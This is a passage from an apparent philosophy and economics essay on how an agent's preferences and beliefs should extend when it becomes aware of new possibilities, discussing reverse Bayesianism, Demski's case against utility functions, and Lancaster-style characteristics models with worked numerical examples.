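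The number grows faster when old options vanish. The table assumes that the new ontology contains five options in total.

| Old options that survive | New options | Strict rankings that keep the old order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 20 |
| 2 | 3 | 60 |
| 1 | 4 | 120 |
| 0 | 5 | 120 |

Five options have only 120 strict rankings, so in the last two rows the old order excludes none of them. The axioms of the representation theorems exclude none either, because they require a complete and transitive order, and every ranking counted here meets that requirement. When the agent also ranks lotteries, the axioms require more, but each new outcome can still take any value on the old scale, as the soufflé could.

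If Ana thinks that adding something harmful to a drink never improves it, then infected clear water must rank below safe clear water. If safe clear water is one of the three old options, this leaves only 3 of the 4 places for the infected water. But this general opinion about drinks and harm is not part of her ranking of clear, cloudy and foul water, and someone with the same ranking might not share it.

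Philosophers who study belief have reached similar conclusions. Stefansson, in *Higher Seminar in the Philosophy of Science*, reports that he and Katie Steele find hardly any general rational constraints on how people respond when they become aware of a theory they had not considered. He thinks there are surprisingly strict constraints, however, on how people may *expect* to respond to growth in awareness that they predict. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew writes that epistemologists have a well-developed account of learning from new evidence but no satisfactory account of how to respond when awareness grows.

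### Three senses of "disposition"

The constructivist can accept all this and answer that the agent's dispositions will determine one ranking out of the 20. Whether they do depends on what a disposition is. On Guala's definition, a system has a disposition to do *B* in circumstances *C* if its causal properties make it do *B* when *C* occurs. Salt, for example, is soluble because it dissolves when placed in water. Premise 4 specifies *B*, a choice among the new options, but not *C*.

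Mahtani asks the corresponding question about credences. If a credence is a person's disposition to bet, we need to know in what circumstances she would bet. The offer of a bet may itself bring a possibility to her attention. A theorist may also credit her with an attitude that never becomes conscious, because that attitude best explains her behavior.

Her main example supports premise 4. You are staying with your friend Bob, who rents a room from a live-in landlord. You hear singing in the shower and wonder which of the two it is. Then the singer shouts something that reveals a second tenant. You will be mildly surprised if this is your first visit and the place looks like communal accommodation, but astonished if you have stayed there many times and know both men well. You had not considered a second tenant in either case, so your conscious opinions do not explain the difference. Mahtani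 concludes that you already had some attitude to the possibility, and that it differed between the two cases.

By the same reasoning, Ana may have attitudes toward things she has never thought about. But Mahtani does not claim that her account covers radically new concepts. The concept of a microbe may be radically new to Ana, whereas a second tenant is only another instance of a familiar kind of thing.

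*Dynamic Awareness* (2020) offers a way to represent vaguer attitudes by modelling agents who know that there may be propositions they cannot articulate. "Shadow propositions" represent an agent's vague conceptions of what it is missing. When the agent becomes aware of a new proposition, it matches it to one of these, and may be unsure which one is right. Ana might have suspected that something unseen in wells makes people ill, and wanted to avoid it, whatever it was. When she hears of microbes, this preference applies to them only if she decides that they are what she had in mind.

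Even if agents have such attitudes, premise 4 could be about what an agent *would* choose once informed, what it *will* choose, or what it *ought* to choose.

What Ana would choose once someone has explained microbes to her may depend on how they are explained. One doctor could begin with an outbreak of cholera, and another by saying that most microbes are harmless. Even if both went on to tell her the same truths, she might refuse clear water from the well after one explanation and drink it after the other. A constructivist can name one kind of explanation as the standard, but needs a reason for choosing it, and Ana's old preferences don't provide one. With a standard in place, the constructivist can criticize some of her choices. If Ana drinks infected water because nobody has told her about microbes, she is not doing what she would do if informed. But the constructivist can't criticize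 what she would do if informed. If the explanation would leave her craving infected water, then on this view the craving is the correct extension of her preferences.

If we consider only what an agent will in fact choose, we have no grounds for criticizing it. Imagine two robots that fetch water and look up its utility in a table. The first robot's table assigns clear, cloudy and foul water utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0. The second robot's table assigns them 0, −0.3 and −1. These utilities differ only in their zero point, so the robots make the same choices, including choices between gambles. Both programs treat a missing entry as 0. When the robots learn to detect infected water, which neither table lists, the first values it the same as foul water and the second values it the same as clear water. Premise 4 is true of both robots, and both have kept their old preferences. But their programmers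 would say, without waiting for further choices, that at least one of the robots has gone wrong.

The robots' different tables extend the same old preferences in different ways, just as Tony's different reasons for refusing pepperoni pizza do. A constructivist can describe both extensions after the fact, but to predict them we would have to look at the tables and the rule for missing entries.

Finally, premise 4 could be about what the agent ought to choose, which is usually the question that matters to the agent. If Ana is wondering whether to drink a glass of infected water, it doesn't help to tell her that her preference will be whatever she ends up choosing. It doesn't help someone buying water for her either, because he has to act before she has chosen. But premise 4 is no longer obvious on this reading. We need an argument that there is something Ana ought to choose, given what she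 wanted before, and we need to know what it is.

The argument therefore looks stronger than it is because "how the dispositions extend" can mean how they will in fact extend or how they should. The factual question is easy to pose and may be easy to answer, but people who worry about ontological crises were asking how the dispositions should extend. Their question remains on the representational reading, though we can rephrase it in terms of preferences. For example, de Blanc's procedure gave infected water a utility of 0.5 in one version of Ana's case, which means that she is indifferent between infected water and an even chance of clear or foul water. If we can ask whether 0.5 is the right translation, we can also ask whether this is the right preference for her to have.

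### Events instead of worlds

Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, thinks that part of the problem comes from attaching utility to complete worlds. He calls the view he opposes "reductive utility". It holds that a rational agent's beliefs are about possible physical configurations of the universe, and that its utility function assigns a number to each configuration and can be computed to any desired accuracy. If the universe consists of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, its utility function has to include a way of finding beauty among quarks. Changes in physics are a serious problem for such an agent, because every new theory replaces the objects to which it had assigned utilities.

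Demski starts instead from what the agent can think about. He adopts Jeffrey's framework, which assigns desirability to propositions. Demski calls these propositions events. No event needs to describe a world completely, and the agent never has to evaluate a whole world. Tables and chairs have the same standing as quarks, because the agent infers both from its experience.

This is an advantage for the temperature agent. While it learns quantum theory, it can keep the proposition "the region is warm", with a desirability of 1, and "the region is cold", with a desirability of 0. Suppose it comes to believe that a certain quantum state makes warmth 90 per cent likely. If it cares only about warmth, the averaging formula gives that state a desirability of 0.9. The agent calculates this from its belief about what the state leads to, without restating its goal in quantum terms.

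Ben Pace, who had held the reductive view himself, gives a further reason to take the agent's standpoint in a review of Demski's post. He says he could have woken up in a world of wands and spells and still been able to act in it. He must therefore have some way of thinking and choosing that does not depend on any one theory of physics.

Demski also wants to allow preferences that reductive utility excludes. Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A program that reads the history of the world day by day can never confirm that the button stays unpressed forever, so it cannot compute the utility of that history. But the agent can still calculate its expected utility with simple arithmetic. If it gives probability 1/2 to never pressing the button, 1/4 to pressing it on the first day, 1/8 to the second day and so on, its expected utility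 starts at 0 and falls to about −3.3 after one day without a press, −6 after two and −7.8 after three. Demski would go further and remove the need for a utility function on worlds by using logical induction, a theory in which an agent may revise its expectations in any way that does not make it too easy to exploit through bets.

A critical review printed under the post agrees that changes of ontology are a real problem but finds "some hint of a solution at best" in Jeffrey's framework. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how observations change their desirability, and then prove that the resulting theory gives useful guidance.

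Both omissions matter in the cases above. The temperature agent could keep its goal only because "the region is warm" remained in its language, and a proposition about the exact position and speed of an atom might not remain. The agent also had to care only about warmth, which no axiom guarantees. Likewise, the averaging formula holds whether Ana cares about her health or about how water looks.

The review also argues that we need not give up utility functions. It cites infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in late 2021 and Kosoy explains in an AXRP podcast interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). The theory keeps the utility function but replaces ordinary expected values with a different kind of expectation. According to the review, this solution has its own caveats, chiefly a condition called the monotonicity principle.

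Its objection about computability is that moving from worlds to events does not always make an agent's expectations computable. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the button gets pressed on day *n* if the program halts after *n* steps. We can compute the probability of any finite stretch of this history. But the probability that the button *ever* gets pressed is the probability that a random program halts, which no program can compute.

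In a later comment, Demski concedes that he had set up "a false dichotomy for illustration". He had combined three separate claims: that beliefs can apply directly to events, that utilities can too, and that uncomputable utility functions seem less strange once they do. He also says Jeffrey had most of these insights decades earlier. His main point still holds, since an agent can have orderly preferences without ranking complete worlds.

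That point does not support the constructivist's five-step argument. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function, even approximately, but easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions. He thinks something like this could be true of their neurons. Such expectations would be inner states that help to produce choices, which is what a realist wants. A realist can therefore replace worlds with events, and a constructivist can keep worlds.

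### Testing proposals about extension

Both readings need some account of which extension an agent should adopt. We can ask of any proposal:

- **Narrowing:** does it rule out some rankings of the new options?
- **Error:** does it say when an agent has extended its preferences wrongly?
- **Procedure:** can someone carry it out?

Five options can be ranked in 120 ways without ties. A rule that requires the agent only to keep its old order leaves 20 of those rankings if three of the options are old, and all 120 if at most one is. The rule detects an error only when the agent reverses an old comparison. It is easy to follow once someone has decided which options in the new ontology are the old ones.

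If the agent's preference is whatever it will choose, the rankings narrow to one only after it has chosen, and no choice can be an error. If its preference is what it would choose once informed, an uninformed choice can be an error, but someone has to find out what the agent would do in circumstances that may never arise. De Blanc's method gives infected water a definite utility and works for small models. By its standard, an agent that values infected water differently has made an error, even if the agent never cared about the features the method preserves.

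A bad rule can do well on all three tests. The rule "Rank anything new below everything old" leaves only one place for a single new option, makes any other placement a mistake, and is easy to follow. But an agent that obeyed it would refuse a cure for its illness just because the cure was new to it.

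## Keeping old comparisons when new possibilities appear

A more modest rule would require an agent to keep its old comparisons wherever they still apply and let it rank everything else as it likes. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø built a theory of awareness growth on this idea. An agent's awareness grows when it conceives of possibilities it had not considered at all, as opposed to learning which known possibility is true. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø 2010) places conditions only on preferences, so the theory is a good test of how far the representational reading can go.

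### Building states from acts and consequences

Savage takes the set of states as given, but Karni and Vierø construct it. They start with a finite set of feasible acts and a finite set of consequences. A state assigns one consequence to every feasible act, so *m* acts and *n* consequences give *n*ᵐ states. Suppose Ana can draw water from a well or a stream, and either may turn out clear or foul. She then has 2² = 4 states:

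| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | clear | foul | clear | foul |
| Stream | clear | clear | foul | foul |

If she discovers a third consequence, infected water, there are 3² = 9 states, the old four plus five new ones. If she finds a spring instead, she has a third act and 2³ = 8 states, since each of the old four splits in two according to whether the spring is clear or foul.

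An agent may also know of an act and a consequence, and later discover that one can lead to the other. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, without realising that mosquitoes carrying yellow fever were breeding in the bowls. Karni and Vierø treat the states in which the act leads to the consequence as conceivable all along, but "null" until the discovery, meaning that the agent doesn't care what it would receive in them. They call states that are not null "feasible".

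The agent ranks all functions from states to lotteries over consequences. One such function is a ticket that gives Ana a 60 per cent chance of clear water if the well is foul. As in Savage's theory, she has to rank many more acts than she can perform.

### The axioms and the result

At each level of awareness, the agent's preferences satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility. Let ≽ stand for its preferences before a discovery and ≽′ for its preferences afterwards. Three further axioms connect the two:

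- **Invariant risk preferences:** if *p* and *q* are lotteries over consequences that the agent knew both before and after, then *p* ≽ *q* if and only if *p* ≽′ *q*.
- **Awareness consistency,** for new consequences: suppose *f*′ and *g*′ match the old acts *f* and *g* on the old feasible states and are the same as each other on the new ones. Then *f* ≽ *g* if and only if *f*′ ≽′ *g*′.
- **Projection consistency,** for new acts: let *E*(*s*) be the set of new states into which the old state *s* splits. If two acts differ only on *s* and *t*, the agent ranks them as it later ranks two acts that differ in the same way on *E*(*s*) and *E*(*t*).

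A version of awareness consistency covers new links. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) reports a proof by Dominiak and Tserenjigmid that the first axiom is redundant given the others. This is easy to see for a new consequence. If Ana preferred lottery *p* to lottery *q* before discovering it, awareness consistency requires her to prefer an act that yields *p* on the old states to one that yields *q* there, when both yield the same thing on the new states. The ordinary axioms then imply that she prefers *p* to *q* outright.

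Karni and Vierø prove that an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when it maximises expected utility at both levels of awareness, keeps its utilities for the old consequences (up to the usual choice of scale), and keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old feasible states:

π(*s*) / π(*t*) = π′(*s*) / π′(*t*).

With a new act, the sets *E*(*s*) and *E*(*t*) replace *s* and *t* on the right.

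Suppose Ana is sure that the stream is clear and gives the well a 0.6 chance of being clear and a 0.4 chance of being foul. Clear water has utility 1 and foul water 0. One ticket offers a 40 per cent chance of clear water if the well is clear, and another offers a 60 per cent chance if the well is foul. Both give foul water otherwise. She is indifferent between them because each has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. After she learns that water can be infected, both tickets still give foul water in all the new states, so she must remain indifferent. The probabilities of the two old states must therefore stay in the ratio 3 to 2. If the new states receive half of the total probability, 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.3 and 0.2.

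This method is called "reverse Bayesianism" because it reverses ordinary Bayesian learning. If Ana started with 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 and then ruled out infection, she would divide 0.3 and 0.2 by their sum, 0.5, to get 0.6 and 0.4.

### What stays free

No axiom determines how much probability the new states receive or how much Ana values infected water. Suppose the new states receive half the probability, all of it on a state in which only the well is infected. Drawing from the well then has an expected utility of 0.3 + 0.5*u*, where *u* is the utility of infected water. Before the discovery, she preferred a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of clear water (expected utility 0.7) to the well (0.6). Afterwards, she still prefers the lottery if *u* is 0 but prefers the well if *u* is 1.

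The probability of the new state also matters. If she values infected water as much as any other clear water and the new state has probability ε, the well is worth 0.6(1 − ε) + ε, which exceeds 0.7 when ε is above 0.25.

Karni and Vierø deny that the missing probabilities are a serious limitation. Bayesians don't tell anyone which probabilities to start with either. Savage derives them from preferences, and a theorist can likewise derive the new probabilities from the agent's preferences over the larger set of acts. This is a fair defence of a theory meant to describe an agent that already has those preferences, but it doesn't help Ana if she is still forming them.

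Chakravarty and colleagues fill part of the gap by assuming that the results of different acts are statistically independent. If Ana finds a spring and gives it a 0.8 chance of being clear, her old probability of 0.6 splits into 0.48 and 0.12, and her old probability of 0.4 into 0.32 and 0.08. They acknowledge that independence often fails. For example, the risks of catching HIV from a shared needle and from unprotected sex both depend on how common the virus is. Two water sources could also share a source of infection. Even when independence holds, it determines only probabilities, so infected water could still have any utility.

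This freedom also affects choices Ana can really make. She used to prefer the stream to the well. Suppose infected water has utility 0 and the new half of the probability goes to a state in which only the stream is infected. The stream is now worth 0.5 and the well 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, so she switches without breaking any axiom. If she thought that only the well might be infected, she would keep drawing from the stream. Chakravarty and colleagues report a general criticism by Chambers and Hayashi, who show that after the discovery of a new consequence, the theory makes no single prediction about choices between feasible acts. The retained ratios appear only in bets like Ana's tickets.

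### Infected water as a new link

We can also describe Ana's discovery without adding a new consequence. Suppose we describe the consequences of drinking as staying healthy, with utility 1, and falling ill, with utility 0. Foul water always made her ill and clear water never did, so this fits her old choices as well as the first description does. She was sure that the stream was safe, and gave the well a 0.6 chance of leaving her healthy.

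What she learns on this description is that the stream can make her ill. This is a new link, and she already has a utility for illness. If she gives the new link a probability of 0.25, the independence assumption yields these numbers:

| Well | Stream | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| healthy | healthy | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| ill | healthy | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| healthy | ill | 0 | 0.15 |
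| ill | ill | 0 | 0.10 |

If consequences are described as states of health, Ana's old preferences determine that drinking infected water is as bad as drinking foul water. They do not determine its value at all if consequences are described as kinds of water. Someone has to choose between these descriptions before applying the axioms.

### Expecting what one cannot describe

In this first theory, the agent always believes that its current list of consequences is complete, however often it has been wrong before. Karni and Vierø's *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014) drops this assumption by adding a placeholder that means "none of the above". Two acts and two known consequences now give nine states. The agent can fully describe four of them, and the other five contain the placeholder. After the agent discovers a third consequence, the placeholder means "none of these three", and there are sixteen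 states.

The agent keeps the probability ratios among the states it could already describe. It also keeps the ratios among the states it couldn't describe, after matching each one to the finer states that replace it. But the total probability of a further discovery can rise, fall or stay the same. Explorers who find a new region may think that less of the Earth remains unknown, whereas the discovery of the structure of DNA opened new questions. Karni and Vierø define this difference in terms of bets, so that an agent has a decreasing sense of ignorance if it becomes less willing to bet that something unforeseen will happen.

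Karni and Vierø also give the unknown a utility. The agent has to be able to settle its bets, and nobody could deliver "something not yet discovered" in a state where nothing new turns up, so they allow this prize only in states that contain the placeholder. Suppose Ana is indifferent between two promises that apply only if something new turns up. One gives her the new thing, whatever it is, and the other gives her a 30 per cent chance of clear water and foul water otherwise. The unknown then has utility 0.3. An additional axiom ensures that this number doesn't depend on what she would get in the states she can describe.

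Their example is a sailor choosing between the known route from Spain to India and an untried route west. Suppose reaching India has utility 1 and sinking has utility 0. If the known route has a 0.8 chance of success, its expected utility is 0.8. Suppose the western route has a 0.5 chance of reaching India, a 0.2 chance of sinking and a 0.3 chance of something the sailor can't imagine. If that unknown outcome has utility *x*, the western route's expected utility is 0.5 + 0.3*x*. He should go west only if *x* is greater than 1, which means he expects the unknown outcome to be better than reaching India.

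A constructivist can welcome this result because it gives a clear meaning to fear or hope about the unknown without claiming anything about what produces them. But it does little to settle how the agent should value a particular discovery, since no axiom connects Ana's 0.3 for the unknown with the utility of infected water once she has heard of it.

### When the old ratios should change

Philosophers have turned reverse Bayesianism into a general rule for belief. *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, by Steele and Stefánsson, states the rule for pairs of incompatible "basic" propositions, which contain no "not", "and" or "or". Richard Bradley defends such a rule as the counterpart of ordinary Bayesian learning, in which people change their beliefs only as much as the new evidence requires. He argues that when people think of prospects inconsistent with the old ones, they should keep their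 old beliefs conditional on the old possibilities.

Mahtani's story of the singer in Bob's shower, described earlier, also raises a problem for the rule. At first, the guest thinks the singer is either Bob or the landlord, with probability 0.5 each. Bob is the only tenant she knows of, so "a tenant is singing" also has probability 0.5. She then thinks of a second tenant and gives that possibility 0.2, and now she can't keep both ratios. If she keeps Bob and the landlord equally likely, they get 0.4 each, and "a tenant is singing" rises to 0.6. If she instead keeps "a tenant is singing" and "the landlord is singing" equally likely, both get 0.5, and Bob falls to 0.3. In *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, Mahtani argues that no plausible restriction of the rule gives the right results, and that we have to consider the attitudes people already had towards the possibilities they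 were unaware of.

Ana faces the same choice. Her 0.6 for clear water covered everything that looks clear. If half of it turns out to be infected, harmless clear water has probability 0.3 and foul water still has 0.4. This keeps the ratio between the probabilities of clear-looking and foul water, but changes the ratio between those of harmless clear water and foul water. My earlier calculation of 0.3 and 0.2 assumed that "clear water" had always meant harmless clear water.

 

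Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds by dividing awareness growth into two stages. People first revise the set of possibilities they recognise, then extend their beliefs to the revised set. He thinks cases like Mahtani's show that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule such as reverse Bayesianism for the second. This seems right about Ana, who can easily preserve her ratios once she has decided which new possibilities correspond to the old "clear water". But the hard question is how she should decide this, and the defence moves that question into the first stage.

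On de Canson's refinement view, the new possibility was already part of an old one. A guest who had left some probability for "somebody else" was never certain that the only tenant was Bob, so her two ratios needn't have been equal to begin with. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that people can always make sense of such a catch-all, because understanding "none of the above" seems to require grasping the full set of possibilities. They accept that someone may have beliefs about a catch-all but don't accept that rationality requires them.

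Their own counterexamples don't depend on matching old propositions to new ones. Suppose you think tonight's film is equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy. It then occurs to you that the language might be easy or difficult. You know the cinema's owner has simple tastes, so you give easy language a probability of 0.8. You also associate easy language with thrillers, so you give a thriller a probability of 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.3 if it is difficult. The overall probability of a thriller is now 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The ratio of the probability of a thriller to that of a comedy has risen from 1 to about 1.6, although you have only divided the old possibilities more finely.

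A defender could say that you should already have reasoned from the owner's tastes to a thriller. Steele and Stefánsson reply that you lacked the idea that connects them. In another defence, you first become aware of language levels without changing any ratio, and then revise your beliefs. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step unmotivated, since nothing further prompts it. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, agrees that the rule has exceptions but still uses it in a general procedure for revising beliefs.

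New scientific theories can have the same effect. Considering special relativity for the first time changed physicists' relative confidence in old claims about whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later extended the original theory so that a discovery can rule out states the agent used to think possible. The extension covers a physicist who rejects an old claim completely, but not one whose confidence only shifts from one claim to another.

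Steele and Stefánsson allow that the rule may be defensible in the restricted setting of Karni and Vierø's model. They suggest that it holds when the new idea is not evidence for one old proposition over the other. Ana's discovery could easily fail this condition. If many of her neighbours are ill, the idea of microbes may lead her to suspect sewage in the well, and so to expect foul water more often than before.

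### Doubts about the old probabilities, and experiments

The rule also requires an agent to trust probabilities that it formed with an incomplete picture of the world. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, shows that even a small doubt about them can matter. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent confident in a view that makes *p* and not-*p* equally likely, and 10 per cent confident in a view that makes *p* twice as likely as not-*p*. It acts on the view it is most confident in. When it becomes aware of a new distinction, there can be many ways to extend each view that keep the old ratios. Suppose the first view splits into ten versions with 9 per cent each, while the second has only one version, with 10 per cent. The agent now acts on the second view, and its odds on *p* change from 1:1 to 2:1.

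The result depends on the agent acting on a single view. If it averaged over the views, its probability for *p* would be about 0.52 both before and after. Still, Schipper offers the procedure as a generalisation of reverse Bayesianism for ideas that shake an agent's confidence in its old picture. He thinks the standard rule is better suited to discoveries that don't transform the agent's outlook, and he expects it to be useful in economics. He and Francetich have applied it to screening, where a seller designs contracts for customers whose types it can't observe.

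The experiments so far concern modest discoveries. Schipper reports that he and Ma tested the axiom of invariant risk preferences in 2017 by making people aware of additional outcomes in some lotteries, and that they could not reject it. Becker and colleagues later ran the first experiment on reverse Bayesianism itself, and Chakravarty and colleagues describe the evidence as consistent with the rule. Failing to reject an axiom only weakly supports it, and learning of another prize in a lottery is very different from learning that clear water can carry disease.

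### Narrowing, error and procedure

The theory excludes every new ranking that reverses an old preference between acts that differ only on old states. This partly answers a complaint by the economist Kelvin Lancaster, quoted in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013), that we can't learn anything about someone's preferences for new goods from a complete map of their preferences among old ones. The paper also shows that the ratios stay the same even if the agent doesn't maximise expected utility, as long as it keeps its ranking of bets on old states against lotteries with stated chances. But the agent can still place a new consequence anywhere in its ranking of consequences.

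The theory counts reversals of old conditional preferences as errors, but the cinema case suggests that some reversals are reasonable. Whether breaking a rule against such reversals is ever irrational depends on what one thinks norms of coherence over time can require. The procedure is simple arithmetic once someone has matched the old consequences to the new ones and supplied the missing probabilities and utilities, but those steps are the hard parts for Ana.

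A representational reader can accept all the axioms, since they constrain only preferences. On this reading, the theorem describes the numbers that fit those preferences, given the convention that a consequence has the same utility in every state. Without this convention, a theorist could give Ana's two old states probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 before the discovery and 0.25 each afterwards, and let her utilities vary by state to compensate. Her preferences would still satisfy every axiom, though the fitted ratio would have changed. This reader therefore takes the theory to be about the retained comparisons and treats the retained ratios as one way of representing them.

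The counterexamples are harder for this reader to accommodate. Steele and Stefánsson would limit the rule to discoveries that are not evidence about the old propositions. If a discovery counts as irrelevant evidence just when it leaves the agent's conditional preferences unchanged, the limited rule is true by definition and can't guide anyone. The rule has content only if we can say what the agent has reason to believe without inferring it from the agent's new preferences. A constructivist about utility who is a realist about belief can do this, but someone who treats both utility and belief as summaries of preference has to find the standard elsewhere.

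## Valuing new goods by their characteristics

In ordinary consumer theory, a person's utility depends directly on how much she has of each of *n* goods. When shops start selling another good, the theorist has to replace her utility function with a new one on *n* + 1 goods. Lancaster objected to this in 1966, in a passage that Karni and Vierø quote, calling a theory that can make no use of the old preferences "a remarkably empty one".

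In *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1976, reprinted from 1966), Lancaster assumes instead that people have preferences over the characteristics of goods, and that each good supplies its characteristics in fixed proportions. The model therefore needs a utility function on the total amounts of the characteristics and a list, called the technology, of how much of each characteristic a unit of each good contains. For small changes in consumption, we can treat a good's value as a weighted sum of its characteristics.

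Suppose a shop sells skimmed milk with 0.1 per cent fat and full-fat milk with 3.5 per cent. A household would pay up to 5.04 kroner for another litre of skimmed and 6.40 for another litre of full-fat. If it cares only about fat and what all milk has in common, the extra 3.4 percentage points of fat are worth 1.36 kroner, or 0.40 per point, and the common part is worth 5.00. A litre of semi-skimmed milk with 1.5 per cent fat should then be worth 5.00 + 1.5 × 0.40 = 5.60 kroner, even if the household has never seen any.

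The household could have made this milk itself by mixing ten parts of skimmed with seven parts of full-fat. The same sum gives milk with 5 per cent fat a value of 7.00, but this is riskier because it assumes the household still wants extra fat as much when it already has plenty. Even so, the model gives a new good a definite value, which the axioms could not do for the cook's soufflé.

### Ana in a second village

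Two characteristics of Ana's water might matter to her: whether it looks clear and whether it is safe. Let a clear look add *a* coins to the value of a jar, and let safety add *b*. She has never heard of microbes, but she has learned from experience how often each kind of jar leaves her well. In her village, all the clear jars are safe and so are 40 per cent of the cloudy ones. She will pay up to 3 coins more for a clear jar, so

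*a* + 0.6*b* = 3.

This equation holds if she cares only about looks (*a* = 3, *b* = 0), only about safety (*a* = 0, *b* = 5), or about both. So it doesn't determine whether she would prefer clear water with microbes or cloudy water without them.

Ana then moves to a second village, where 80 per cent of clear jars and 60 per cent of cloudy jars are safe. Let *w* be the extra amount she pays for a clear jar once living there has shaped her choices. Then

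*a* + 0.2*b* = *w*,

and the two equations together determine both weights.

| Extra paid for a clear jar in the second village (*w*) | Value of a clear look (*a*) | Value of safety (*b*) | Which she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | Safe cloudy water |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Safe cloudy water |
| 2.25 | 1.875 | 1.875 | Neither |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | Infected clear water |

So variation in Ana's old choices can settle how she ranks two options she has not yet conceived. This helps the constructivist, because the calculation uses no evidence about Ana except what she pays for jars of water.

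It does assume that a clear look is worth the same to her whether or not the water is safe. A third village could test this. If all the clear jars there are safe and so are 80 per cent of the cloudy ones, the gap in safety is again 0.2, and she should again pay *w*. If she pays more, she cares more about looks when the water is safe, and two weights are not enough to describe her. (A property may also matter in some contexts and not at all in others.)

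The calculation also assumes that Ana's expectations match the true frequencies. If illness starts several days after drinking, she may never connect the two. She would then keep paying 3 coins in the second village, and the theorist would conclude that safety is worth nothing to her, even if she would pay a lot to stay well. Her payments, like the purchase of health insurance, fit more than one combination of belief and value.

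### Estimating the weights

Economists usually have to infer the weights from what people buy. The economist W. M. Gorman showed in 1956 how prices can help. Blow, Browning and Crawford (2005), in *Revealed Preference Analysis of Characteristics Models*, state his result as follows. If a consumer buys good *k*, which contains an amount *a*ₖⱼ of each characteristic *j*, then its price is

*p*ₖ = Σⱼ *a*ₖⱼ π ⱼ,

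where πⱼ is what a little more of characteristic *j* is worth to that consumer in money. The price of a good that the consumer doesn't buy must be at least as high as the corresponding sum.

"Hedonic" studies relate the market prices of goods to their characteristics. In the Danish data that Blow and colleagues used, for example, organic milk cost about 1.20 kroner a litre more than conventional milk, but a household that never bought organic milk may have valued the organic characteristic at much less than that. Market prices also depend on sellers, whom Sherwin Rosen included in his 1974 theory of such markets. Gorman's approach takes prices as given and models only the consumer.

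Many later studies follow a method that Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes published in 1995, which can work from market shares without records of individual purchases. *Quantifying the Benefits of New Products* (Petrin 2002) describes a version in which each consumer picks the product with the highest utility. This utility has three parts. The first is common to all consumers and depends on the product's price, recorded characteristics and unrecorded quality. The second reflects how the consumer's tastes for the characteristics differ from the average, and the third is a random liking for that particular product. The economist looks for weights that reproduce the observed market shares. Products of high unrecorded quality also tend to cost more, so the economist needs another source of price variation, such as differences in costs, to estimate how much buyers dislike paying.

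Petrin gives an example of how changes in the available products reveal tastes. Three cars, two roomy and one cramped, differ only in interior space, and each has a third of the market. In another year, one of the roomy cars is no longer for sale. If the other roomy car now gets two thirds of the market, the buyers of roomy cars evidently wanted the space. If the two remaining cars get half each, there is no sign that buyers differ in how much they want it.

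### The blue bus

The random liking causes problems if the model relies on it too heavily. In *Measurement of Consumer Welfare*, Nevo (2012) works through a 1960 example that he credits to Gérard Debreu. Half of a town's commuters drive to work and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus with the same price and service, and the commuters are colour-blind.

In a plain logit model, each option's share is proportional to e^δ, where δ is its average utility. The car and the red bus have equal shares, so we can set δ = 0 for both. The blue bus is just like the red one, so it also gets δ = 0, and the model predicts that a third of the commuters will choose each option.

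| | Before | Plain logit forecast | Forecast from characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Red bus | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Blue bus | not available | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The logit forecast is wrong because the model draws each commuter's liking for the blue bus at random, independently of their liking for the red one. If commuters care only about characteristics such as price, speed and comfort, the second bus gives drivers no new reason to stop driving.

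The logit model also implies that commuters are better off. Its measure of their welfare is the logarithm of the sum of the e^δ terms, which rises from ln 2 to ln 3. Once the true shares are known, an economist can correct the model by lowering δ for both buses to ln 0.5. The predicted shares then match the true ones, and welfare falls back to ln 2, as it should. But this correction lowers the utility of the red bus, even though neither the bus nor what commuters want has changed.

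Nevo concludes that the logit model fails to predict what happens when the new option arrives, but that in this example it can still give the right welfare figure once we have seen what people chose. A constructivist could accept the repaired numbers as a summary of the new choices, but those numbers would not have helped anyone decide beforehand whether to buy a blue bus.

### The minivan

Petrin applied the richer method to the minivan, which Chrysler introduced in the United States in 1984. He estimated how much money the average buyer would have needed to be as well off without one. The estimate depended heavily on the demand model. All figures are in 1982–84 dollars.

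| Model | Average gain per buyer | Part due to observed characteristics | Part due to random liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | 13,652 | −81,469 | 95,121 |
| Logit corrected for unrecorded quality | 7,414 | −44,249 | 51,663 |
| Tastes for characteristics vary | 3,171 | −820 | 3,991 |
| Tastes vary, with data on buyers | 1,247 | 851 | 396 |

The first row implies that buyers would have paid over $22,000 on average for a vehicle that cost less than $9,000, despite strongly disliking its observed characteristics. Petrin preferred the last model, which was also fitted to facts about buyers, such as their average family size of 3.86, compared with 2.58 for all households. With this model, he estimated that minivans produced a total gain of about $2.9 billion from 1984 to 1988. Almost all of the gain went to consumers, including people who bought other cars at lower prices because of competition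 from minivans.

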